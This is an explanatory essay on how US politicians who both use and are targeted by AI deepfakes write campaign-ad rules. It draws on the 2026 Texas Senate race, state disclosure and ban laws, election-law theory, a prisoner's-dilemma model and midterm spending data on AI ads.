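# How regulators who also benefit from a technology shape its rules: AI in election campaigns and the lessons for frontier AI

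## What is AI campaign content, and who makes the rules for it?

In the United States, elected politicians write most of the rules on how election campaigns may use artificial intelligence. They also run in those elections, so they and their rivals can use the technology against each other. In the 2026 race for a US Senate seat in Texas, for example, one candidate had tried to outlaw the kind of advertisement that his opponents later made about him.

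In February 2025, James Talarico, a Democrat in the Texas House of Representatives, introduced a bill against faked campaign videos. Texas already had a 2019 law against them, which Dale's CNN report, *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, describes as one of the strictest in the country. Anyone who makes such a video and publishes it within 30 days of an election, intending to deceive and to hurt a candidate or sway the result, can go to jail for up to a year. Talarico's *H.B. No. 2795* (2025) would have removed the 30-day limit, so that the ban applied all year, and added a lesser offence for altered still images. The bill got no further than the House elections committee, and the legislative tracker BillTrack50, in *TX HB2795* (2025), lists it as dead on 2 June 2025.

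A year later Talarico was the Democratic nominee for the US Senate. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, released an 85-second ad in which a lifelike fake Talarico reads out his old tweets. The tweets were real, but Talarico never gave the reading, and there is no evidence that he made the admiring asides added to it ("oh, this one is so touching"). In June a conservative nonprofit, Citizens for Sanity, posted six ads with AI-generated material mocking him, including one that shows him in a dress singing altered words to "My Favorite Things". The group's ads drew roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, according to the PolitiFact article *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026). In September his Republican opponent Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, released an ad in which a fake Talarico scrawls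 on a Bible in crayon. Talarico responded that he had "tried in the legislature to ban AI deepfake videos in political campaigns", as quoted in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026).

Talarico's bill, H.B. 2795, might not have helped him in his Senate race. The Texas ban covers only races for state office, according to Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law*, and the bill amended the same section of the election code without mentioning federal races. Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat Texas has elected to the Senate since 1988, as Cobler reported in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (2026). That gives him a vote in Congress, which can write a rule for federal races.

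### What the term covers

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. AI campaign content is any campaign text, image, audio or video made wholly or partly with generative AI, whether or not it is deceptive. "Deepfake" is a narrower term for realistic audio, images or video, made or altered with AI, of a person saying or doing something they never said or did.

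Much AI campaign content is routine. The head of a Democratic fundraising firm told the Washington Post that AI can draft a fundraising email as soon as news breaks (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 59 percent of consultants said they used AI at least weekly, and most were not using it to create ads, according to the polling site FiftyPlusOne. Routine drafting raises the usual question of whether the email is true, but it does not fabricate a record of something a candidate said or did, and few people propose to ban it.

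Open caricature is harder to ignore, though it has a long history in print. John Cornyn, the sitting senator whom Paxton challenged in the Republican primary, posted AI images of Talarico as "Taxula", a fanged vampire clutching a tax bill, and of the former congressman Beto O'Rourke as "Franken-Beto", a monster with stitches. The Texas Tribune (2026) collected these and other AI ads from the primaries, in which both parties used the technology. Nobody is likely to mistake these caricatures for real images. But Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told Dale he doubted most people would immediately know that the Republican committee's ad with the tweets was fake.

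Many ads fall between the vampire and the tweets. The Citizens for Sanity song has an absurd premise but a lifelike face. An earlier Paxton ad showed Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman. Its figures move unnaturally, some people in the background have no faces, and small text at the end labels the footage satire. A viewer who scrolls past quickly may miss these signs. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune that "lots of people mistake parody for actual content", and that the makers of such ads are too often pleased when viewers take them literally. If she is right, an exemption for satire will sometimes cover ads that deceive people, and campaigns have some reason to make such ads.

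Campaigns can also use fakes to make their own candidate look better. One of Crockett's ads ends with an image of her among dozens of supporters. Google's chatbot Gemini classified the image as AI-generated, though such tools make mistakes and her campaign did not say whether it was. If the crowd was fake, the ad misled voters without harming any opponent, so a rule that punishes only harm to a candidate would not cover it.

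### Labels and bans

Most rules on AI campaign content are either disclosure laws or prohibitions. A disclosure law allows the content if it carries a label disclosing how it was made. California requires political committees to mark such ads with the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". A prohibition bans certain deepfakes even when they are labelled, often only for a set period before an election. Minnesota bans circulating unauthorised deepfakes of candidates with the intent to injure the candidate or influence the election. Both examples come from WashU Law's *Political Media*, a survey of state statutes. Disclosure laws are much more common than prohibitions; Solender counted 27 states with the former and four with the latter in October 2026. A few states, including Montana and Virginia, instead let people sue over the unauthorised use of their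 face or voice, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

Talarico's bill mixed the two forms. A clear label would have been a defence for an altered still image but not for a video, so even a large, legible "AI GENERATED" would not have protected the makers of the tweet ad, whose actual label was small, mostly faint and in a bottom corner. The bill also exempted cartoons and caricatures that a reasonable viewer would take as satire, but only in its definition of an altered image, not in its definition of a deepfake video. The maker of a satirical video would have had to rely on the prosecutor failing to prove an intent to deceive.

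The Texas House passed a milder measure, *H.B. No. 366*, in April 2025, but the state Senate never did. The bill would have required disclosure in political advertising with substantially altered images, audio or video, and it explicitly covered officeholders and candidates, among others. It came from Dade Phelan, a Republican and former speaker of the House who had faced many attack ads the year before (The Texas Tribune, 2025).

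### Who writes the rules

State legislatures have written most of the rules so far. They write each state's election code, the governor signs or vetoes their bills, and some mix of election boards, prosecutors and private lawsuits enforces the law. In a typical dispute, New York's Democratic Party complained to the state Board of Elections in August 2026 that Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, was running AI-made ads without the notice that the state's disclosure law requires. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, an Associated Press report (Goldin, 2026), describes one of the ads, in which a fake Governor Kathy Hochul and a fake Mayor Zohran Mamdani stroll through a park and make themselves look bad.

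Congress can legislate for federal elections (president, Senate and House), but as of October 2026 it had passed no law specifically on AI-generated political ads. Two federal agencies have some authority under older statutes. The Federal Election Commission administers the campaign-finance law for federal candidates, which governs who may give money, how much they may give, and what an ad must tell viewers about who paid for it. No party may hold more than three of the commission's six seats, and most decisions take four votes, so neither party's commissioners can adopt a rule alone.

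The Federal Communications Commission licenses radio and television stations and also regulates automated phone calls. It regulates political ads mainly through the stations that air them, so its broadcasting rules don't cover an ad that appears only on YouTube or X. Its authority over phone calls did apply in 2024, when a consultant to a Democratic presidential campaign commissioned an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice for robocalls urging people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary.

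The president nominates the members of both commissions and the Senate confirms them, so the commissioners, though unelected, owe their seats to people who run for office.

All of these bodies are bound by the First Amendment, which protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, often even when it is false. Courts therefore tend to review limits on political speech under strict scrutiny, which requires the law to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.

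### A stake on both sides

Several of the officials with power over Texas legislation have used AI against their opponents. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick presides over the state Senate and has a large say in which bills reach a vote there. Over the Labor Day weekend of 2026, he released an ad with AI versions of three Democrats, including Talarico and Patrick's own challenger, Vikki Goodwin. In the ad, the AI Goodwin proposes a brisket tax at a football game, and the AI Talarico eats tofu at another. The San Antonio Current asked how serious such an official could be about regulating the technology. In June, Governor Greg Abbott, who can veto bills, had posted an image of what looked like a female Talarico. According to a Gemini check, Google's AI had edited or generated most or all of the image.

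The record doesn't clearly show that these men let the Texas bills die to keep AI content available for their own campaigns. Talarico's bill had a nearly identical companion in the state Senate, Johnson and Kolkhorst's *S.B. No. 893* (2025), which the Senate's State Affairs Committee approved by 11 votes to 0. Opponents with no campaign to run included FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, which argued that both bills could make criminals of Texans who share political memes and satire. A legislator may have been persuaded by that argument or used it as an excuse, and the outcome alone doesn't show which.

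Patrick, Abbott and Talarico all had a "two-sided stake", meaning the position of a rule-maker who gains from using a technology and is harmed when others use it. The gain and the harm need not be equal, and probably were not in 2026, when Republican candidates and groups accounted for 88 percent of spending on AI ads, by the estimate that Shuham reports. Talarico made a selling point of not using AI, and one of his ads carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI". But a politician who has no use for deepfakes this year may want them in the next race, when the law will probably still be in force.

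The two-sided stake differs from regulatory capture, the more familiar worry about regulators and their interests. In capture, the regulated industry gains influence over its regulator. This may happen through lobbying, the prospect of a well-paid job later, or the regulator's reliance on the industry for information. The concept assumes that the regulator and the industry should be independent but have become too close. The usual remedies therefore try to restore that independence, for example by limiting gifts or requiring a waiting period before an official may take a job in the industry.

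Legislators who make the rules for AI campaign content are also its users and targets. A state representative can learn how a deepfake law would affect them from their own campaign manager, without a lobbyist, and no waiting period can separate legislators from their own re-election. A captured regulator leans towards the industry, whereas a politician who fears deepfakes but also finds them useful could favor a strict ban, a weak one, a ban with a convenient gap, or no law at all. AI companies also lobby legislatures, so capture can happen too, but it would be a separate influence and would need its own evidence.

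Self-interest is therefore easy to allege but hard to demonstrate. We would expect H.B. 2795 from a legislator worried about voters, and equally from one worried about his next opponent. We cannot observe Talarico's or Patrick's motives, but we can compare these rules with those that courts, election commissions and other countries have made on the same subject, to assess whether people without this stake would have written different ones.

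## What should we expect from rule-makers who both gain and lose from a technology?

Legislators wrote the rules for their own elections long before generative AI existed. They draw district boundaries, regulate campaign money and decide how votes turn into seats, and any of these choices can help or hurt their own careers. Election lawyers and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, and their work suggests four predictions about deepfake laws. The first is that politicians who use deepfakes will keep the rules weak. The second is that those who fear deepfakes will write rules that shield themselves from criticism. The third is that rivals who fear each other will agree on mutual restraint. The fourth is that legislators' personal stake will matter little, because their decisions depend mostly on ideology, constitutional law and public opinion.

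For these predictions, self-interest means only what a legislator stands to gain and lose from deepfakes themselves. A broader definition could explain any vote. A legislator who backs a deepfake ban because it is popular and she wants to be re-elected is also serving her own interest, but she would back a popular bill on road repair for the same reason. Her vote for the ban therefore counts as the influence of public opinion.

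### Users and targets

A politician who expects to use deepfakes would prefer no law against them. If voters demand one, the politician would prefer a law that sounds strict but changes little. Such a law might allow any deepfake with a label in small print, apply only for a few weeks before the election, or exempt satire so broadly that most attack ads qualify. The strongest version of this prediction is that such a law passes easily because its supporters give up nothing, while stricter bills fail in committee with little public notice.

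Several of these features also have innocent explanations. Courts want limits on political speech to be narrow, so a legislator who sincerely wants a ban to survive a lawsuit may well add a short window and a satire exemption. Free-speech concerns are less likely to explain a fine smaller than the cost of the ad, or a decision to leave complaints to an office with no staff to handle them.

Politicians who expect to be targets have reason to want a strong law, though not necessarily a fair one. This prediction draws heavily on "Politics as Markets", a 1998 article by the law professors Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes. They compared democratic politics to a market in which parties compete for voters, and warned that those in power may use the law to shut out competition. They called this a lockup, a term from corporate takeovers. Courts already take a "hard look" at company managers who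 protect their own positions, and Issacharoff and Pildes wanted judges to be as sceptical of politicians, according to passages quoted in *Electoral Superintendence*.

A lockup need not favour one party over the other, because incumbents from both may share an interest in hindering challengers. *Rick Pildes on The Danger of Incumbent-Protecting Campaign Finance Laws*, a post on the law blog the Volokh Conspiracy, makes this argument about campaign finance. Such laws need the votes of incumbents, who will probably support reforms that strengthen them against challengers and reject those that weaken them. The problem is worse when voters know little about the rules.

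By the same reasoning, we might expect a deepfake law to protect candidates and officeholders before anyone else. It would define harm loosely, perhaps as any injury to a candidate's reputation, and it would cover parody. It might also exempt officeholders themselves, letting a governor's office publish the kind of video that the governor's critics could not.

Such a shield can be hard to distinguish from an honest protection for voters. A ban on the Republican committee's ad about Talarico would have protected voters from a fabricated performance, but it would also have removed an effective way to remind them what he had really written.

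Critics of Issacharoff and Pildes make a related complaint. Richard Hasen, another election-law scholar, called the pair's approach a "shallow theory" because it did not tell courts how to intervene when political competition fails. Levinson and Sachs, writing in the Yale Law Journal, ask how to distinguish the entrenchment of those in power from ordinary democratic politics. Almost every election rule helps someone, so a benefit to incumbents doesn't show that they wrote the rule to get it. Courts have not adopted the market approach. Twenty-five years after the article, Su observed that judges around the world still mostly weigh individual rights against the interests of the state.

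### A two-party example

The predictions of weak rules and self-protective rules each come from considering only one kind of politician. Most politicians could both use the technology and be targeted with it. The simple example below uses invented numbers to illustrate what can happen when two such politicians face each other.

Suppose that parties A and B compete in an election. Each gains an amount *g* by using deepfakes and loses an amount *h* when its rival uses them. Let *g* be 2 and *h* be 3 for both parties. The four possible outcomes are:

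| | B uses deepfakes | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses deepfakes** | A: −1, B: −1 | A: +2, B: −3 |
| **A refrains** | A: −3, B: +2 | A: 0, B: 0 |

A does better by using deepfakes whether B uses them (−1 instead of −3) or refrains (+2 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both parties use deepfakes and each ends up with 2 − 3 = −1, though both would prefer the 0 they get when neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to refrain won't solve it, since each party gains by breaking the promise whether or not the other keeps it. A binding ban would solve it, and both parties should vote for one. The same holds for any numbers as long as *h* is larger than *g* for each party.

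The ban binds only if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the 2 that a party gains. A fine of 10 is not enough if the party has only a one-in-ten chance of paying it, because the expected penalty is then 1. The enforcer also has to be even-handed. If an ally of A enforces the ban and punishes only B, then B refrains while A carries on, which leaves B with −3, worse than the −1 it had with no law. Rivals who really want mutual restraint should therefore insist on an enforcer that neither controls, or on a right to sue each other directly.

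The example also assumes that a deepfake hurts the other party more than it helps the party using it. When A uses one, A gains 2 and B loses 3. In a two-candidate race, any change in the margin that helps one side hurts the other by the same amount, so the extra loss must come from something else, such as the money spent on responding, the distress of the person depicted, or voters' declining trust in both parties. If deepfakes only moved votes from one candidate to the other, no ban could make both parties better off.

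Now suppose the parties differ. A is good at deepfakes and not very vulnerable to them, so its *g* is 4 and its *h* is 1. B has a *g* of 1 and an *h* of 4. When both use deepfakes, A gets 4 − 1 = +3 and B gets 1 − 4 = −3. B wants a ban, and A blocks it if it has the votes or a veto. If B controls the legislature, it can pass the ban anyway, but that would be one party imposing a limit on the other rather than mutual restraint. The political scientists Helmke and Paine (2022) describe a similar problem with unwritten norms. Restraint requires both parties to cooperate, and a party that existing institutions favour has reason to stop cooperating. Whether American parties are closer to the even case or the lopsided one depends on how much their use of AI actually differs.

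A might still accept a ban if it feared that its advantage would not last. Suppose that A expects the roles to be reversed with probability *q* while the law is in force. Mutual use is then worth +3 to A with probability 1 − *q* and −3 with probability *q*:

3(1 − *q*) − 3*q* = 3 − 6*q*

A ban is worth 0, so A accepts it once *q* exceeds one half. This condition is demanding because A must think it is more likely than not to end up on the losing side. If B makes the same forecast, B expects −3 + 6*q* from mutual use, which becomes positive exactly when A starts to accept the ban. B then expects to have the advantage and no longer wants the ban. In this version, the two agree only if each is more pessimistic about its own future than its rival is.

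A shared harm makes agreement easier. Suppose that voters come to distrust all political video, which lowers the value of mutual use by a further 1 for each party. Mutual use is now worth 2 − 6*q* to A and −4 + 6*q* to B. Both amounts are negative when *q* is between one third and two thirds, so both parties then want a ban. Uncertainty about the future can therefore produce an agreement, but only if mutual use also does some harm to both parties.

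Real legislatures are more complicated than this. Parties include members in safe and unsafe seats, and outside groups such as Citizens for Sanity make deepfakes without asking a party's permission. A and B could also stand for challengers and incumbents instead of parties. With the lopsided numbers, challengers then benefit from cheap attack ads and incumbents suffer from them. Only the incumbents vote on bills, so they pass the ban, which is the self-protective law that Issacharoff and Pildes would lead us to expect.

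### Rules made before anyone knows whom they help

The probability *q* has a long history in constitutional theory under another name. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in the resulting society. Real legislators know who they are, but Vermeule (2001) pointed out in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* that a constitution can still make it difficult for them to know who will benefit from a decision. In a blind trust, for example, an official who regulates the stock market hands her investments to someone else and doesn't know what she owns, so she cannot tell which decision would make her richer.

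Vermeule distinguished this from an ordinary conflict-of-interest rule, which works in nearly the opposite way. A judge who owns shares in a company may not hear its case, so the judge is certain not to benefit from the ruling. Legislators cannot all step aside from election law, because nobody would be left to vote on it. It is more practical to keep them uncertain about whether they will benefit, and Vermeule described four ways of doing so.

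One way to make it harder for legislators to write rules that favor themselves is to require that laws apply only to future conduct. A legislature that could punish last year's deepfakes would know whose ads it was punishing. Another is to require general rules, so that legislators who target their opponents risk restricting their allies too. Vermeule used hypothetical statutes to show why either requirement can fail without the other. A law that puts to death everyone who has *previously* stolen is general, but legislators who have never stolen know they are safe. A law against future theft by "anyone named Vermeule" applies only to the future, but its target is obvious. A deepfake law can have a similar defect without naming anyone. If only one party makes AI videos, a generally worded ban on them restricts only that party.

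The remaining methods concern time. Legislators find it harder to predict who will benefit from a law that is difficult to repeal, since it will apply to elections far in the future. Delaying a law's start also makes its effects harder to predict. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, for instance, a change in congressional pay cannot take effect until after the next House election. Similarly, a deepfake ban that began two elections from now would not apply to the race that the legislators writing it are already planning. Politicians have sometimes noticed when neither party stood to gain from a decision. In 1886 Senator Sherman recommended acting on a bill about counting presidential votes early in an administration, "when no party advantage can be derived from our decision".

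The two-party example suggests a limit to what uncertainty about future roles can achieve. If A has no idea whether the roles will reverse, *q* is one half and mutual use is worth 0 to it, the same as a ban. A then has no selfish reason either to block a ban or to support one. Vermeule argued more generally that self-interest motivates people to act, so rules that suppress it may reduce what the American founders called "energy" and lead legislators to do less. He thought this tolerable for Congress, whose excessive activity the founders feared. A legislature that doesn't know its own interests might therefore produce a fair deepfake bill or none at all.

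Uncertainty about whom a rule will affect also ends when officials apply it to a real case. Vermeule noted that officials who later interpret a rule know how it would affect their current interests and can exploit any ambiguity in it. For example, a legislature might define "materially deceptive" in an off year without knowing whose ads the definition would cover, but an election board applying it in October knows whose ad it is judging.

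*Politicians as Fiduciaries* (Rave, 2013) proposes that courts treat politicians like company directors, who owe their company a duty of loyalty. Judges look closely at deals in which a director has a personal interest, but less closely if disinterested people have approved the deal. Rave argues that courts should similarly be strict in reviewing district maps that legislatures draw for themselves, and mostly defer to maps drawn by independent commissions. The threat of strict review would give legislators a reason to hand the job to a commission. A later chapter by Rave, *Institutional Competence in Fiduciary Government*, responds to the objection that judges know too little about politics to do this well. He argues that judges also know little about business, and that corporate law addresses this by encouraging directors with a conflict to seek approval from someone without one.

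The proposal fits district maps better than deepfake laws. States have to draw districts, so a court always has a map to review, but they don't have to pass deepfake laws. A court applying Rave's test could strike down a ban that incumbents wrote to protect themselves, but it would have nothing to review if politicians who like using deepfakes let every bill die. A neutral commission couldn't earn much deference for a ban either, because courts would probably apply strict scrutiny whoever wrote it.

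### How much does self-interest explain?

The reasoning so far assumes that politicians respond to their own stake in a technology. The remaining prediction is that they mostly don't. The strongest form of this prediction is that conservatives who distrust regulation vote against a deepfake law, progressives who distrust technology companies vote for it, legislative lawyers trim it to what the First Amendment allows, and legislators follow the polls on everything else. If so, knowing who uses deepfakes wouldn't help us predict the law.

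In *Why politicians like electoral institutions*, Bowler, Donovan and Karp (2006) tested self-interest against ideology and values by surveying members of parliament and parliamentary candidates in Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand about proposals to change electoral institutions. They measured self-interest by whether respondents had won or lost under the current rules, since winners have a reason to keep those rules and losers have a reason to want different ones. Winners were less supportive of change than losers. Winners also shared their preferences whether their party was in government or in opposition, which fits the idea that incumbents share interests across party lines.

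But ideology and attitudes to democracy weakened the effect, and Bowler and colleagues concluded that pure self-interest was "an incomplete explanation". The evidence about parties is also less settled than the published article suggests. In an earlier conference version, *Preferences Over Democratic Institutions* (2004), the strongest opponents of change were winners from governing parties and the strongest supporters were losers from parties out of power, which leaves more room for party advantage as an explanation. Both versions rely on what politicians told a survey, and winners may differ from losers in other ways. For example, being comfortable with existing institutions may have helped some politicians win.

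*The Limits of Electoral Reform* (Bowler and Donovan, 2013) describes how incumbents' preferences changed with the electoral rules in San Francisco. In the 1970s, most members of the city's Board of Supervisors had won city-wide elections, and they opposed a switch to districts. Voters approved districts anyway in 1976, and the city elected a new board that way the following year. When voters narrowly restored city-wide elections in August 1980, the supervisors who had won in districts put a measure on the November ballot to bring districts back, but it failed. Both groups had respectable arguments about representation, which in each case favoured the system that had elected them.

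The supervisors' defeats show that politicians do not always get the rules they want. Bowler and Donovan argue that self-interested politicians face resistance from rivals and may have to persuade voters. They cite Qvortrup's figures on 69 attempts to change national or regional electoral formulas between 1980 and 2010. Of the 50 attempts that did not need voters' approval, 94 percent succeeded, compared with 47 percent of the 19 that did. The referendum requirement may not explain the whole gap, because places that have one may differ from others in many ways. Still, a legislature that can act alone seems to have considerably more freedom, and most deepfake bills need no popular vote.

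Recent evidence from American states suggests a larger role for ideology. Citizens in some states can force a referendum on a law the legislature has just passed. In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 votes by legislators on 33 laws challenged this way in ten states with the referendum results in their own districts. Legislators voted with their district's majority 66 percent of the time. When their ideology conflicted with their constituents' opinion, they followed ideology 72 percent of the time. Close races, media attention and the chance to run again did not reliably make them more likely to vote with their district's majority. Matsusaka found some signs of pressure from party leaders, but the effect was modest.

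These results support one part of the prediction and count against another. Ideology mattered most in Matsusaka's data and public opinion was secondary, so the popularity of deepfake laws would not be enough to explain why they pass. Matsusaka also studied whether legislators vote to please their constituents, on matters that included same-sex marriage, the minimum wage and hunting wolves from aircraft, rather than how they vote when they both gain and lose from what they regulate. Legislators who ignore their voters on such matters can still pay close attention to a law about ads attacking them.

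A deeper problem arises when we apply the result to deepfakes. Matsusaka measured ideology by legislators' past votes, and his two broad groups, conservative and progressive, were essentially Republicans and Democrats. If one party also uses deepfakes much more than the other, ideology and self-interest would both predict a party-line vote on a ban.

Munger (2011), in *Self-Interest and Public Interest*, accepts the evidence that politicians are often public-spirited, but argues that models of selfish politicians remain useful for designing institutions, because institutions should guard against the worst cases. This is a good reason to build safeguards into a deepfake law, but it doesn't help explain why legislators wrote the laws they did.

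### What would tell the predictions apart?

Each prediction has consequences for who sponsors a bill, who votes for it, what it contains and how officials enforce it.

| Prediction | Sponsors | Votes | Text and exemptions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users keep rules weak | Few from the side that gains most | Easy majorities for mild bills; strict ones stall | Small labels, short windows, broad exemptions for campaigns | Low fines, slow procedures, no clear enforcer |
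| Targets shield themselves | Incumbents of either party, often after an attack | Incumbents vote together across party lines | Special protection for candidates and officeholders; covers parody; leaves out officials' own use | Quick court orders, mostly against critics and challengers |
| Rivals restrain each other | Members of both parties | Support from both parties where their stakes are similar; deadlock where they are not | Same duties for incumbents, challengers, parties and outside groups | Penalties large enough to deter, from a body neither party controls |
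| Self-interest matters little | Legislators with a record on technology or speech | Same divisions as on similar bills outside elections | Wording follows court decisions and other states' laws | Similar to that of other election laws |

A large bipartisan majority for a bill is very weak evidence of mutual restraint. Legislators who use the technology would vote for a weak law, those targeted by it would vote for a protective one, and any legislator would vote for a popular one. Even voting for a strict bill requires little sacrifice from a member who expects it to fail later. The unanimous committee vote in the Texas Senate is therefore weak evidence that the committee's members wanted a ban.

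A change in who benefits would be more informative. Suppose a party opposes a ban while its own deepfakes are more effective, then supports one after its rivals catch up. Self-interest would explain the switch more easily than ideology would, because legislators' ideological positions tend to be stable over their careers. Matsusaka quotes the political scientist Keith Poole's remark that they "die in their ideological boots". If the party instead kept its position after losing its advantage, that would be good evidence for ideology. Researchers would have to check that public opinion and the case law had not changed at the same time.

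Exemptions are useful evidence of rule-makers' own interests when nothing outside the legislature required them. Free-speech law can explain why legislators exempt satire, but it less easily explains why they would make a video illegal when it comes from a challenger and legal when it comes from a governor's press office. If legislators ban even obvious parody after their own lawyers have warned that courts will probably reject the ban, that suggests they wanted protection badly enough to take the risk.

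Enforcement may provide the clearest evidence, because it can penalise a politician's own side. If officials fine campaigns from their own party at about the same rate as others, after adjusting for how many deepfakes each party makes, the law is working as a mutual restraint. If violations are common but nobody is ever fined, that supports the prediction of weak rules. An absence of cases could also mean that the law deters people, so researchers would need to know how many unlawful deepfakes are circulating.

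Comparing laws in which the same legislators have different stakes would also help. Politicians can be victims of sexual deepfakes, but their campaigns have little use for making them. If a legislature punishes sexual deepfakes severely and campaign deepfakes lightly, one possible reason is that its members want to be able to use campaign deepfakes themselves. Another is that the First Amendment gives political speech more protection. To tell these reasons apart, researchers would also need to study rule-makers who work under the same speech law but do not run for office.

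## Which politicians gain from AI campaign content, and which are harmed?

In the 2026 midterm elections, Republican candidates and groups paid for most of the AI-made advertising that researchers found, and its best-known targets were Democrats. On that evidence, the parties looked more like the lopsided case in the two-party example than the even one. But campaigns buy the ads they expect to work, and their expectations may be wrong. Some politicians also benefit from AI without buying an ad or making a fake.

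### Who paid for the ads

The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a university research group that tracks political advertising, has the fullest count of ads made or enhanced with AI. By late May it had found 33, of which 20 had first run since the start of April. By early September it had found 164, and spending on AI ads had reached at least $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). The group's next update put spending at $137 million through 11 October (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026), compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaigns. After the election, Deck (*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026) reported a final total of $187 million, crediting the journalism institute Poynter.

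| Count up to | Ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Ads with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | – | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 88% | 27% |
| After the election | – | $187 million | – | about 90% | – |

Deck describes the final 90 percent as a share of the ads, but it is probably a share of the money. Wright (2026), in *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn't Going Anywhere*, reported that Republicans and their allies spent $169 million, which is 90 percent of $187 million. If the figure is a share of the money, Republican spending rose from about $66 million in early September to $169 million, while everyone else's rose from about $14 million to $18 million. Democrats watched these ads for months and mostly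 did not respond with similar ads.

Republicans' larger advertising budget explains little of the gap. In the two weeks to 11 October, the Republican side spent $267 million on Senate races and the Democratic side spent $196 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). Republicans therefore accounted for 58 percent of the two-party total, far below their share of AI ads. The AI ads that researchers identified also made up less than 2 percent of all political advertising spending, based on an estimate of more than $10 billion cited in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026).

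The true share is higher, because the Wesleyan researchers can count only the AI content they recognise. They look for ads that carry an AI notice, follow reports from journalists and the tracking firm AdImpact, and have coders flag suspicious visuals for the team to confirm. These methods easily catch an ad from the Maine governor's race in which Barack Obama pats a Republican on the back while the man holds a pile of cash, but are much less likely to catch an AI-made handshake used in place of stock footage.

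The method also makes the trend harder to interpret. The coders had only just started work in May, so some of the rise from 33 ads to 164 came from more thorough searching. This also affects the share of ads with labels, because searching for AI notices finds labelled ads, and coders who watch everything else then add unlabelled ones. The fall in that share from 48 to 27 percent therefore doesn't establish that campaigns became less open over the summer. Even 27 percent is probably too high, since unlabelled ads are the hardest to find.

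The undercount might have exaggerated the party gap, if Democrats mostly use AI in ways that nobody notices. University of Washington researchers studied campaign websites and posts from 2023 to 2025 and found a much smaller difference between the parties in ordinary text and images. That finding is compatible with the Wesleyan figures, which cover paid advertising, mostly video, and are measured in dollars, so a few rich groups can shift the total. The Wesleyan figures also come from 2026, after a boom in AI video that had barely begun in the earlier period. Staff in both parties may use AI to draft and illustrate, while Republicans are more willing to put a fake version of an opponent on television.

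Surveys of the people who make the ads suggest the same. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 83 percent of political professionals use AI for work at least weekly, up from 59 percent a year earlier, and that more Republicans than Democrats use it daily. In FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 20 percent of Republican consultants and 11 percent of Democratic ones considered undisclosed AI ads ethical, while most in both parties said they disapproved.

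Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that the gap comes from the parties' different attitudes to AI. Campaigns worry about how their own voters will react to a new tactic, and President Trump's support for the AI industry has made Republican voters more tolerant of the technology. This explanation would make the Republican advantage temporary. Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll in which 63 percent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, although people can oppose a local data centre and still enjoy AI ads about politicians they dislike.

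### What the ads do for a campaign

Republicans say AI ads are cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Speed also matters, because an ad that responds to the news is worth less a week later. But AI doesn't lower the price of airtime, and the 220 ads in the October count cost an average of more than $600,000 each to run. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay on 78 election deepfakes from 2024 similarly argues that generative AI makes misinformation cheaper to create but not to distribute.

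The savings therefore matter most to a candidate who can get attention for free. Spencer Pratt, a candidate in California, became widely known partly through AI videos of himself and his opponents in scenes inspired by comic books. Fans made many of them and Pratt shared them on his own accounts, an arrangement that means a campaign doesn't have to pay for production or airtime.

AI can also create footage of events that never happened. An attack ad used to need a real clip, an actor or a narrator, but now it can show a fake version of the opponent delivering the attack. Ads from three states show how differently sponsors have used this.

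In Georgia, the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff was a target of AI-generated campaign content for about a year. The campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman who later won his party's nomination, released a video in which a fake Ossoff mocks farmers and defends a government shutdown, according to CBS News' *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake*. In the autumn of 2026, the Senate Leadership Fund also ran ads against him. The fund is a pro-Republican super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of a candidate. Its ads build on reports of his campaign's spending on hair and makeup. They show Ossoff having beauty treatments and say he "talks pretty" but has "an ugly record". As Solender notes, the ads carried no AI notice, and Georgia law did not require one. Ossoff called them a "slippery slope" towards destroying truth in political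 debate and said they should come down at once.

A Michigan ad was more open about its use of AI, which it disclosed both on screen and aloud, and arguably more damaging. Front Line Action, another super PAC, placed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed in a made-up family photo with the podcaster Hasan Piker and four women wearing niqabs. In another scene, he plays a board game with cards such as "Celebrate 9/11". The group defended the ad as "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in reporting about his associates and supporters. A label would not address the main complaint against the ad, which is that viewers will remember El-Sayed beside those cards even if they know the scene is fake.

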